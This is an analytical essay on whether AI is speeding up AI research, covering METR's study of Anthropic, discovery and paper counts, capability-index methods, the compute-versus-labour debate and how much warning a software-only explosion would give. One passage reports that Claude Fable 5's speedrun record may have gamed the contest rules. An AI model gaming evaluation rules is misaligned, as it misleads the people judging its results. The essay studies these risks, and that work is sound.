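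Even if chip production halted, individual companies could still add hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. A leading company could keep expanding for years by outbidding other users for capacity, and Anthropic and Google already rent some from SpaceX. Statistics on world chip stocks would not show this expansion, so the resulting gains could be mistaken for faster progress on fixed hardware.

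A company could avoid much of this confusion by measuring the third factor directly. Every few months, it could give its latest agents the same research tasks on the same type of chip, and record how much computing they needed to finish each task to the same standard. Payroll and chip purchases wouldn't affect the result. If the computing needed halved in eight months, then in six, then in four, AI labour would be accelerating on fixed chips, even if the company's budget didn't change.

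## What can publications and public discoveries show?

If AI speeds up AI research, papers and discoveries should become more common. But a company close to automating its own research would have good reason to hide its methods from rivals, so papers on the most important methods might become rare. Both changes also have ordinary causes.

### Vulnerabilities, proofs and efficiency records

*How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR, is the broadest attempt to count discoveries. Cunningham and Rush had AI agents collect public data on discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, then audited the results as well as they could. They plotted each series, marked January 2026 as a date when effects of AI might become visible, and looked for a change in slope. They counted every discovery, whoever made it, so they didn't have to decide how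 much credit AI deserved. The method is informal, though, and it can't show that AI caused a change in slope.

Disclosures of software vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers could exploit, sped up the most. The fourth column of the table shows the 2026 count scaled to a full year.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | 2026 rate relative to 2025 | Share of 2026 flaws marked as AI finds |
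|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a file-transfer tool | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1% |

Some of the extra flaws are more than minor. Two of cURL's nine flaws in 2025 rated above "low" severity, compared with 14 of the 36 in 2026. But the number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited grew only 10% in the first half of 2026, while disclosures grew 45%. Attackers often take months or years to exploit a flaw, so the gap may narrow.

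Cunningham and Rush found that mathematics had probably sped up, but the change was hard to measure. The number of combinatorics papers added each month to arXiv, a public server for research papers, rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. AI also helped solve three problems from well-known lists, but most such lists are too short to show a trend. Mathematicians had solved just under two problems a year from Ben Green's list of 100, so one or two extra solutions could be luck. The much longer list of problems posed by Paul Erdős shows a speed-up, but part of that speed-up began in 2024, for reasons Cunningham and Rush can't explain.

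The third group, algorithms, matters most for a software-only explosion. None of its seven series clearly accelerated. Several hold hardware fixed, which is rare in data on AI progress. For example, each development version of the chess engine Stockfish plays 20,000 games on the same machine against the same older opponent. Stockfish has gained around 50 Elo points a year since 2013, with no recent speed-up. A language model is credited in only one change to Stockfish, which made the program 0.6% faster.

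Speedruns are closer to real AI research. An AI system set the newest acknowledged record for CIFAR-10, an image-classification task, by cutting the time about 23%, which is not an unusually large improvement for that contest. Fable 5's faster run has not yet been acknowledged and may have gamed the rules. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which uses a small language model, the five contributions attributed to AI made up a fairly small share of the overall progress. Progress there has been more regular since September 2025, perhaps because some contestants used AI without saying so.

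Cunningham and Rush find the lack of acceleration puzzling. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported that a simple AI system beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried, at trivial cost. Cunningham and Rush suggest that people may have spent far more on using AI to find vulnerabilities than on using it for optimisation, that AI may be worse at optimisation, that the data may be poor, or that companies may be keeping their efficiency gains secret.

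Differences in disclosure alone could produce this pattern. Someone who finds a vulnerability usually has to report it before anyone can fix it. A proof brings prestige and gives rivals little they can use. A better training method is worth most while rivals don't have it. Still, an AI company has no obvious reason to hide improvements to a chess engine, and Stockfish's progress didn't speed up either.

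Contestants may also have weaker tools than company researchers. Anthropic limits how much Claude Fable 5 helps with requests aimed at developing frontier language models, and at first did so without telling users. If these limits affect speedruns, public records understate what the unrestricted model could do.

### Mathematics after August

The mathematical part of the study was soon out of date. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results from an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the release contained 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Complete computer-checked proofs accompany 42% of the results.

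One of these proofs shows that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros in only a thin, narrowing strip of that region. Another paper, in computability theory, addresses whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions.

A count of solved problems would now show an obvious jump, but the date of that jump would depend on OpenAI's publishing decisions as well as its model's abilities. *OpenAI一次性发布700篇数学论文* (王, 2026) reports that OpenAI consulted a group of mathematicians for weeks before it released the 700 math papers. If a company made discoveries steadily for a year and published them all at the end, a monthly chart would show no discoveries for eleven months and a spike in the twelfth.

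The number of attempts matters too. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems, so it made at least some progress on roughly 9%. Suppose its next release reported progress on 800 of 16,000 problems tried. The number of results would more than double, but the success rate would fall to 5%. The company might simply have spent more on computing or chosen harder problems.

### From proofs to AI research

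A computer can check a new proof, but a new training method usually needs experiments. With a fixed stock of chips, mathematics could therefore speed up enormously while AI research was still held back by experiments waiting for chips.

Toner and colleagues describe a broader version of this doubt. Some experts at their workshop thought that AI was automating tasks that are unusually easy to specify and assess, in which case fast progress on them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner. Public data are also biased toward such tasks. Cunningham and Rush point out that a field usually has a single numerical score only where answers are easy to check, and that peers judge most scientific work on its quality instead.

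That makes the slow progress on speedruns more surprising, because training time is easy to check. There may be few easy improvements left, as in Epoch AI's test of invention.

The mathematical results weaken the claim that AI can't produce important new work. The zeta-function paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, yet the mathematician Frank Calegari called the result one that "no one ever imagined" proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. If recombining known methods can achieve this much in mathematics, it could also achieve a lot in AI research, though the public efficiency records haven't shown this so far.

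### More papers

Papers are easier to count than discoveries, but paper counts are much worse evidence. The public list for the 2027 meeting of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, contains 1,665 papers, compared with about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems, even when the authors don't understand the problem or why anyone studies it.

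STOC changed its rules at the same time, so the two totals aren't fully comparable. Authors may now appear on at most five submissions, and they must give their names, let the organisers post their papers publicly, and record a video explaining the work. These rules probably discouraged some people, in which case the underlying increase was even larger. But under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, any paper without a video by 16 November is considered withdrawn, and the count of 1,665 dates from before that deadline, so it may include papers that were later withdrawn.

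The call for papers also required authors to submit their work to arXiv before the conference deadline. This would raise the number of theory papers on arXiv that autumn even if nobody had done any extra research.

Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027, but earlier evidence gives little reason to believe that AI research tripled in a year. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) analyzed arXiv papers and found that their number had grown fastest in AI, where titles and abstracts had also become more alike. Papers across the fields he studied did not seem to contain more results, whether he counted figures, tables or theorems.

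Some of the extra text is bad. About one in 277 biomedical papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

The flood of papers also distorts estimates of r that use papers as a proxy for researchers, as Ho and Whitfill's do. Suppose software efficiency and the number of papers both triple, but real research effort grows by only 50%. An estimate based on paper counts would put r at 1, when the true figure was about 2.7. Returns could therefore appear to collapse just as AI made papers easier to write.

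### What companies keep to themselves

AI companies were becoming more secretive well before AI could do much of their research. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted both, along with the training method and the amount of compute, citing competition and safety. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

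John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his colleagues searched for papers from all 317 private AI companies that reached a valuation of over $1 billion between 1998 and 2025. More than half had never produced a paper with one of their own researchers as first or corresponding author, as 许 (2026) reports in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*. OpenAI had about 4,500 staff, but only eight had published five or more qualifying papers. The study excludes blog posts and technical reports, where these companies now usually announce their work, so it measures a retreat from journals and conferences better than secrecy.

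Discoveries can also appear without a paper. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, announced in a tweet a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. Hammersley (2026), in *Frontier models, transparency and trust*, notes that he didn't post a preprint. A count of papers would have missed one of the year's most prominent AI discoveries, at least at first.

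Even large releases can leave out how the work was done. OpenAI supplied its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of its October results. Leech and colleagues say it wrongly called these summaries "reasoning traces". The group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted warned that private models could put company laboratories ahead of the rest of the field and cut mathematicians off from their own subject.

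Commercial secrecy is enough to explain most of this without a breakthrough. Nur Ahmed, who studies AI at the University of Arkansas, told reporters covering Ioannidis's study that drug companies can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, whereas AI companies gain little by disclosing a technical advance. Google published the transformer in 2017 and patented parts of it, but competitors built their businesses on it without paying. According to a Reuters investigation, Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish, out of concern for trade secrets (described in Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

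Companies may also keep quiet for safety reasons. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that staff at both companies worry about releasing their strongest models. A company that held back a dangerous model might also hold back the methods behind it. Outsiders could not tell whether the company was doing this for safety or to protect a commercial advantage, although silence for safety reasons would coincide with very capable AI.

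A company's silence about its research is only weak evidence that it is close to automating that research, because most AI companies already have strong reasons to be secretive. Suppose an observer starts with a 10% chance that a company is close. Such a company would go quiet 90% of the time, but any other company would go quiet 70% of the time to protect its trade secrets. If the company then goes quiet, the observer should raise the chance only to 12.5%. These numbers are invented, but silence would also be weak evidence with any realistic ones.

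A sudden change in what a company publishes would be somewhat more informative, for example if it stopped publishing on automated research but still published on other topics. Toner and colleagues suggest watching the gap between the best model a company uses internally and the best one it has released. A widening gap could mean that the company values its best model more for its own research than for sales, but safety testing or a shortage of chips for customers could also widen it.

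### What to count instead

A useful publication index would count efficiency gains that someone outside the original team had reproduced. It would also have to weigh them by size, since ten tiny speedrun records can matter less than one large one. The simplest unit is a doubling:

doublings of efficiency = log₂(compute needed before ÷ compute needed after)

If the hardware stayed the same, the 23% cut in the CIFAR-10 record equals about 0.4 doublings on this scale. For language models, the compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019. That is about 9.5 doublings, or a baseline of roughly 1.35 a year. Two doublings in one year could be luck, but two, then three, then four in successive years would be hard to explain that way.

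The people running the index would need to test each year's improvements together, at several model sizes, and tune the old method just as carefully. For each improvement, they should record when researchers found it, how many ideas those researchers had tried, and what part AI played. Otherwise a delayed release or a larger budget could look like faster discovery.

The index would still miss anything companies kept secret. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses one remedy, the AI Futures Project's proposal for "total research transparency". Under this proposal, anyone could see nearly everything AI researchers see, including training code. No leading company comes close to that level of openness.

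More modestly, companies could publish the size of their efficiency gains without the methods. Toner and colleagues say some companies already track how much compute they need to reach a fixed training result, and an auditor with access could reproduce a sample of these figures. If the public index stayed near 1.35 doublings a year while audited company figures rose to three, outsiders would know that unpublished progress had sped up.

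## Has AI progress sped up, and is AI the cause?

Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as they had before, according to METR, which carried out the most detailed outside study so far. METR thinks AI is now the main cause of the speedup. Critics have offered other explanations, including extra computing power for experiments, and Anthropic has withheld most of the evidence that could help settle the matter.

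### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, about two and a half full-time-equivalent METR staff studied how Anthropic develops its models. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models. METR took no payment except free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

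Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

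METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, the remaining 20% means that Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Anthropic's staff had no consensus about AI's share. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks other non-AI factors probably contributed substantially when the acceleration began in late 2025.

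AI was still mostly helping people and could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training. But researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the kinds of evidence that METR saw but could not describe in public, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can see that benchmark scores rose faster, but not how much faster algorithms improved or why METR settled on 80% rather than, say, 40%. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months, but Globaia notes that METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project.

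Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is plausible, since a method that doubled the pace of progress would be valuable to a rival. Brinsa also reports that Anthropic's private estimate in August was already a factor of just under two, so METR and the company roughly agree. But they used much the same data and could both have misread it.

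### How a capability index is built

Epoch AI introduced its index in October 2025 because individual benchmarks kept saturating. The index uses item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the ability of the candidates and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. The usual form is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and the slope a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. No model has to take every benchmark, as long as the models have enough benchmarks in common.

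Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the online note *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few scores connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable to scores on Epoch AI's index.

Combining benchmarks reduces the problem of saturation but doesn't remove it. Suppose a is 0.2. A model at the benchmark's level of difficulty scores 50%, and a model two points more capable scores 60%, an easily detected gap. A model 20 points above the benchmark scores 98.2%, and two more points raise that only to 98.8%. The difference between 98% and 99% corresponds to about 3.5 index points, or almost three months of progress at 15 points a year, but a few badly written questions could also produce it. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so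 the scores of the newest models, which matter most for detecting a speed-up, are also the least reliable.

The estimate also has a weakness in how the capability scale is spaced. Capability has no natural unit, so whether a five-point gain near the top equals a five-point gain lower down depends on the assumptions about task difficulty built into the statistical model. When METR varied those assumptions, the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each AI model's score, so it does not mean there is a 95% chance that progress sped up by at least half.

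METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. It suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The first explanation would favour the lower figure. METR also warns that Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, in which case even a return to its normal pace would look like acceleration.

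### A bend or a jump?

To look for a speed-up, Anthropic fits two straight lines that meet at a chosen date, then divides the second slope by the first. The choice of date can change the result greatly. In Anthropic's April 2026 analysis for Claude Mythos Preview, a break at Claude Opus 4.5 (released in November 2025) gave a rise from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. A break at Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, gave a slope of 67.4 points a year after the break and a ratio of 4.28. The second result depended on very few models released over about two months, and Mythos Preview was far ahead of the rest.

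A single large jump can look like a lasting increase in the pace of progress. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year, jumps by six points overnight, and then goes on rising by 15 points a year. In the year starting just before the jump, the index gains 21 points, so progress appears to be 1.4 times as fast. Over two years, it appears to be only 1.2 times as fast. The only way to tell a jump from a lasting speed-up is to wait for more models.

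Mythos Preview belonged to a new family above Opus, previously Anthropic's largest, so a jump was to be expected. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and scored close to the old trend, so the gain looked like a one-time jump rather than a lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support this interpretation, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased internal models rule it out. Adding the most recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

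A jump and a faster slope could both be real. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous commenter had Claude redraw METR's graph using only the largest model family at each date. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before matched the data well. In another version, the slope changed ten weeks after an early form of Mythos Preview became available, to give researchers time to start using it, and the new slope was 1.69 times as steep as the old one.

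| Analysis | Pace after the break, relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| METR, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic in April 2026, break at Opus 4.5 | 1.86 |
| Anthropic in April 2026, break at Opus 4.6 | 4.28 |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos and a new slope | 1.63 |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos and a new slope ten weeks later | 1.69 |

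All of these analyses show some acceleration, but nearly all of them draw on the same few models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, a lasting speedup to about 1.5 times the earlier pace seems fairly well supported, and a doubling is plausible.

On their own, the Opus models' scores have been rising by about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. That can't continue for long, because the smaller Opus models would overtake the larger Mythos models. dprkay suspects that Anthropic has been distilling Mythos into its smaller models, which would let them catch up quickly once and then slow down.

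### Did Anthropic just arrive late?

AI progress had already sped up once, in 2024, when developers began using reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. AI agents could still do little research at the time. Epoch AI estimates that scores on the public index rose by about 8 points a year before the speedup and 15 after, although scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The time horizons that METR measures also began to grow 40% faster in October 2024.

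In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist attributes that earlier speed-up almost entirely to OpenAI, whose models pulled ahead and so set the pace of the frontier. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up in 2024, but they showed one of about the same size in late 2025, which is visible in public scores alone. Neither company has sped up twice. nostalgebraist therefore questions whether AI agents caused Anthropic's speed-up, since it could have come from the same change in training as OpenAI's, a year later.

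This is a good objection, and METR's public evidence doesn't answer it. Ruling out faster growth in training compute is not enough, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing the total. If some other developers had already sped up during the baseline period, such a shift would also help explain why METR's estimate fell when it included them.

But the timing counts slightly against this explanation. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the company would need to have expanded this kind of training only much later. METR also saw compute figures for each kind of training and still favoured AI as the cause, for reasons that Anthropic redacted.

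The essay *METR Time Horizons* argues that the rapid progress since 2024 came from scaling up reinforcement learning and will fade in 2026 or 2027, once such training takes up a sizeable fraction of compute spending. If scaling up reinforcement learning also explains the speedup at Anthropic, the company's slope should level off or fall. If AI is causing the speedup, the slope should keep getting steeper as the models improve, unless something else holds research back.

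METR's own account combines the two, with non-AI factors important at first and AI dominant later. That is possible, but AECI has risen along a fairly straight line since October 2025, so the effect of the non-AI factors would have had to fade about as fast as AI's grew. dprkay instead proposes that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. The scores are too noisy to tell a straight line from one that bends slightly upwards.

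Hiring may have contributed as well. Two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. A third favoured an explanation that appears in the published version only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

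Training compute did not grow any faster than before, so software has to supply all of the extra growth in effective compute:

software speed-up = 1 + (overall speed-up − 1) ÷ software's usual share of progress

If software normally supplies two-thirds of progress, doubling the overall rate of progress requires software to improve 2.5 times as fast. If it supplies half, software must improve 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's contribution to it are both uncertain.

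Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so that software progress is proportional to the square root of each. Making software improve 2 to 3 times as fast without extra compute therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Growth in staff and chips made up for this at the old pace, but to sustain the new pace, AI has to add more labour every month. Cotra estimates, with wide uncertainty, that after several months of faster progress the necessary uplift would be about 10 times, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put the uplift from their best internal model at about 12 times on average, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

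If progress really has doubled, the first step holds even if AI caused only 80% of the doubling. AI would then have had to make software progress 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast, which is within Cotra's range. The result depends much more on whether progress has doubled. With METR's all-developer figure of 1.4 instead of a doubling, and the same 80%, AI would have made software progress only about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast, which would require 2.2 to 2.7 times the original amount of labour.

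The second step depends on how easily labour can replace chips (σ). If σ is 1 and labour and chips have equal weights, software progress 2.5 times as fast requires a labour uplift of 6.25. Ryan Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour lowers this to 5.3, and the range he considers plausible, from 0.7 to 0.3, gives uplifts from 3.7 to 21. With equal weights and a σ of 0.71, the required uplift is about 11. With equal weights and a σ of 0.5, no amount of labour would be enough, because research on fixed chips could never go more than twice as fast. So if chips are a serious bottleneck, AI labour alone is a less believable explanation for what METR measured.

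Cotra gives no detailed calculation for the third step, which matters most. The table assumes that software progress runs 2.5 times as fast as before, that labour and experiment compute have equal weight, and that both software efficiency and research effort used to triple every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume. That makes r equal to 1. The last column sets r to 1.89, the highest central estimate that Chan and colleagues rely on.

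| Time since software progress sped up | Labour uplift needed if r is 1 | Labour uplift needed if r is 1.89 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 3 months | 14 | 9.7 |
| 6 months | 32 | 15 |
| 12 months | 169 | 36 |

Cotra's figure of 10 is consistent with AI becoming the main cause of the acceleration only in the past few months, but not with AI alone doubling progress for a full year, which would require an uplift that nobody at Anthropic reports. Either something else contributed for much of that year, the acceleration was smaller than METR's central estimate, or r is well above 2. The first possibility agrees with METR's view of late 2025.

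METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives a rough check on the size of the uplift. METR randomly assigned people either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and each person spent eight hours of their own working time trying to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast as those with Opus 4.6. Everyone did the same task, so people could not drift towards work that suits AI.

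If Fable 5 makes people ten times as fast as they would be without AI, then Opus 4.6 must already have made them about 5.5 times as fast. That is more than the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview, which is a stronger model than Opus 4.6. The comparison is loose, because the pilot was small and covered one well-defined task, and Anthropic's researchers now have better models than Fable 5. But it suggests that a tenfold uplift is at the high end of what is believable.

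Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, so METR's result surprised at least one person who had studied the question closely. Cotra goes further, writing that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation points to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. That holds only if uplift keeps rising fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and if AI labour caused the speed-up so far.

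### Who bought the chips?

In Cotra's calculation, experiment compute keeps growing at its old rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks a sensible company would have increased it faster. If AI lets researchers test ten ideas in the time they used to need for one, chips for experiments become more valuable, and the company should get more of them.

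He uses Greenblatt's formula, with its exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for R&D compute. If AI multiplies research labour by K, the benefit of one more unit of compute rises, because it is proportional to (labour ÷ compute)^0.55. If the price of compute stays the same, the company adds compute until the ratio of labour to compute is back where it started. It then has K times as much of both, so progress is K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast.

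Measured in doublings, labour accounts for 55% of that gain and compute for 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR credited to AI, attributing 44% of the acceleration to AI labour and 36% to R&D compute. The remaining 20% is unexplained.

METR's confidence about training compute doesn't address Tadepalli's point, because final training runs use only a minority of R&D compute. A company could greatly expand its experiments while its training runs grew at the usual rate. METR also saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next year, but Tadepalli replies that this is true because Anthropic can get more of it. Some of the researchers METR interviewed seem to support him. One said that people can "spam 10 ideas" and see what works, and another described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

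### How strong is the objection?

Tadepalli says the weak point is the assumption that the price of compute stays constant. Extra chips have to be bought or diverted from training and serving customers, and each one may cost more than the last. He calculates that labour's share of the combined gain rises from 55% to 80% only if each doubling of compute makes the next unit about 2.5 times as expensive. If labour and compute are complements, as the interviews suggest, labour's share stays below 75% even if each doubling makes the next unit four times as expensive.

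His main claim, that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, is easier to overturn. In the same formula, AI labour's share reaches half once each doubling of compute raises the cost of the next unit by just 15%. Anthropic probably faced rising costs, since it was renting a lot of expensive short-term capacity by the third quarter of 2026.

Another reply is that Anthropic may have been slow to reallocate its chips. That would justify giving labour 80% of the credit only if the company had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" by this, since the leading companies constantly think about how to divide their compute.

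METR's figure could also hold if labour had a higher weight, but that weight would have to be about 0.9. In this kind of formula, a company that spends efficiently divides its budget in proportion to the weights. AI companies spend more on R&D compute than on research staff, which suggests that labour has a lower weight than compute. With the two-thirds weight for compute that Ho and Whitfill use, AI labour would account for only about 27% of the total acceleration.

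Public spending figures give Tadepalli's argument less support. In You's analysis, Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year since 2023. For compute to explain its part of a 2.5-fold rise in the pace of software progress, R&D compute would have had to reach 2.5 times its trend. To do that within a year, it would have had to grow tenfold instead of fourfold. If total spending grew only fourfold, the share going to R&D would have had to rise from, for example, 28% to 70%. OpenAI's share was already about 74% in 2024, so such a low starting point at Anthropic seems unlikely.

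But spending may have sped up recently. Anthropic spent more than twice as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in the average quarter of the first half, though higher prices account for some of the increase. It could also have moved chips from one kind of R&D to another, for example from generating training data to running experiments. On the public evidence, extra compute probably explains some of the acceleration, but the full adjustment in Tadepalli's model looks too large.

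Part of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought extra chips only because AI had made them more useful, it is fair to credit AI with the whole gain, including the part that came from the extra chips. That is a natural way to explain why progress sped up at one company, but it shouldn't be used to predict what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing.

### Taking the chips away

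The table shows what each explanation implies for the pace of progress if hardware is fixed. It uses Greenblatt's formula and assumes that software normally accounts for two-thirds of progress and now improves 2.5 times as fast, which doubles the overall pace. A pace of 1 is the rate before AI assistance.

| | AI labour did it alone | AI labour and extra R&D compute did it together |
|---|---|---|
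| Labour uplift | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| R&D compute, relative to its old trend | 1 | 2.5 |
| Software progress without the extra R&D compute | 2.5 | 1.66 |
| Overall progress without it | 2.0 | 1.44 |
| Overall progress if training runs also stop growing | 1.67 | 1.10 |

Anthropic's scores would look the same today under either explanation. If its chips were fixed, Anthropic would still progress two-thirds faster than before AI assistance under one explanation, but only a tenth faster under the other. In both cases, progress would then slow unless AI labour kept growing, because experiment compute would no longer grow each year to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

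The second company's AI labour would also be further from sustaining an acceleration by itself. An uplift of 2.5 is close to Kwa's estimate for the spring of 2026 and would be possible without AI doing anything remarkable, while an uplift of 5.3 or more would mean AI had already transformed research at Anthropic.

AI labour uses chips too. dprkay notes that the OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile of AI use was using about $7,500 of tokens a day by mid-August 2026, twice as much as five weeks earlier. If that figure reflects the prices customers pay, OpenAI's true cost may be a tenth as high, but usage still could not double every five weeks for long. With a fixed stock of chips, every increase in usage would leave fewer chips for experiments until better software let the agents run on less compute.

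A company could find out which column it is in from its own records. Anthropic has proposed publishing how it allocates compute and how much of its research is done by AI. A quarterly series going back to early 2024, with compute for experiments separated from compute for final training runs and for AI agents, would show whether R&D compute rose above its old trend when the models began to improve faster. A single snapshot would not help much with this. Anthropic could also compare research teams whose compute budgets stayed flat with teams whose budgets grew. If the first group sped up nearly as much as the second, AI would account for most of the speedup.

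## How much warning would the signs give, and how could they mislead?

In Chan and colleagues' worked example of a software-only explosion, progress takes about seven and a half months to go from two to ten times its starting speed. Outsiders took longer than that to learn of Anthropic's speed-up. The company's models began improving faster around October 2025, and METR published its assessment thirteen months later, on 5 November 2026.

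### From twice the pace to ten times

The example assumes that AI does all of the research and that a shortage of chips never holds it back. Its endless series of ever-shorter doublings would fit into 19 months, and the pace follows a simple rule:

months until the pace is m times the starting pace = 19 × (1 − 1/m)

The pace doubles after 9.5 months and reaches ten times its starting rate after 17.1 months. Other values of r change only the total, which is 19 months here. The table keeps β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months. Its last column shows how fast progress would be when the news reached the world, if that took thirteen months.

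| r | Pace doubles after | Pace reaches tenfold after | Time between | Pace after 13 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 47 months | 85 months | 38 months | 1.2 times |
| 1.2 | 17 months | 31 months | 14 months | 1.6 times |
| 1.39 | 9.5 months | 17 months | 7.6 months | 3.2 times |
| 1.89 | 4.9 months | 8.7 months | 3.9 months | Past tenfold |
| 1 or less | Never | Never | – | No faster than at the start |

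In this model, the pace always goes from double to tenfold in four-fifths of the time it took to double. If doubling took a year, the pace would reach tenfold less than ten months later.

These figures don't describe Anthropic's past year, because people still do much of the company's research and its stock of chips has been growing. The thirteen months do show how long such information can take to become public. About ten of them passed before METR began its study, the study took eleven weeks, and publication took another week. Faster publication would have shortened the delay very little, but continuous measurement inside the company, open to someone outside it, could have shortened it by most of a year.

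The example also leaves out the jump in pace that full automation might itself cause, which could eliminate the remaining warning time at once. In the simulation by Davidson and Houlden at Forethought, software doubles every three months before full automation. With their median eightfold jump, it would then double about every eleven days. Someone waiting for the pace to double would see it jump straight past that point, so any useful warning would have to come while AI was still taking over the work.

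However, the scenario has no pauses for people to understand new developments, check that the AI is safe or assess legal risks. A company that stopped for a month after each new model would lengthen the timetable considerably.

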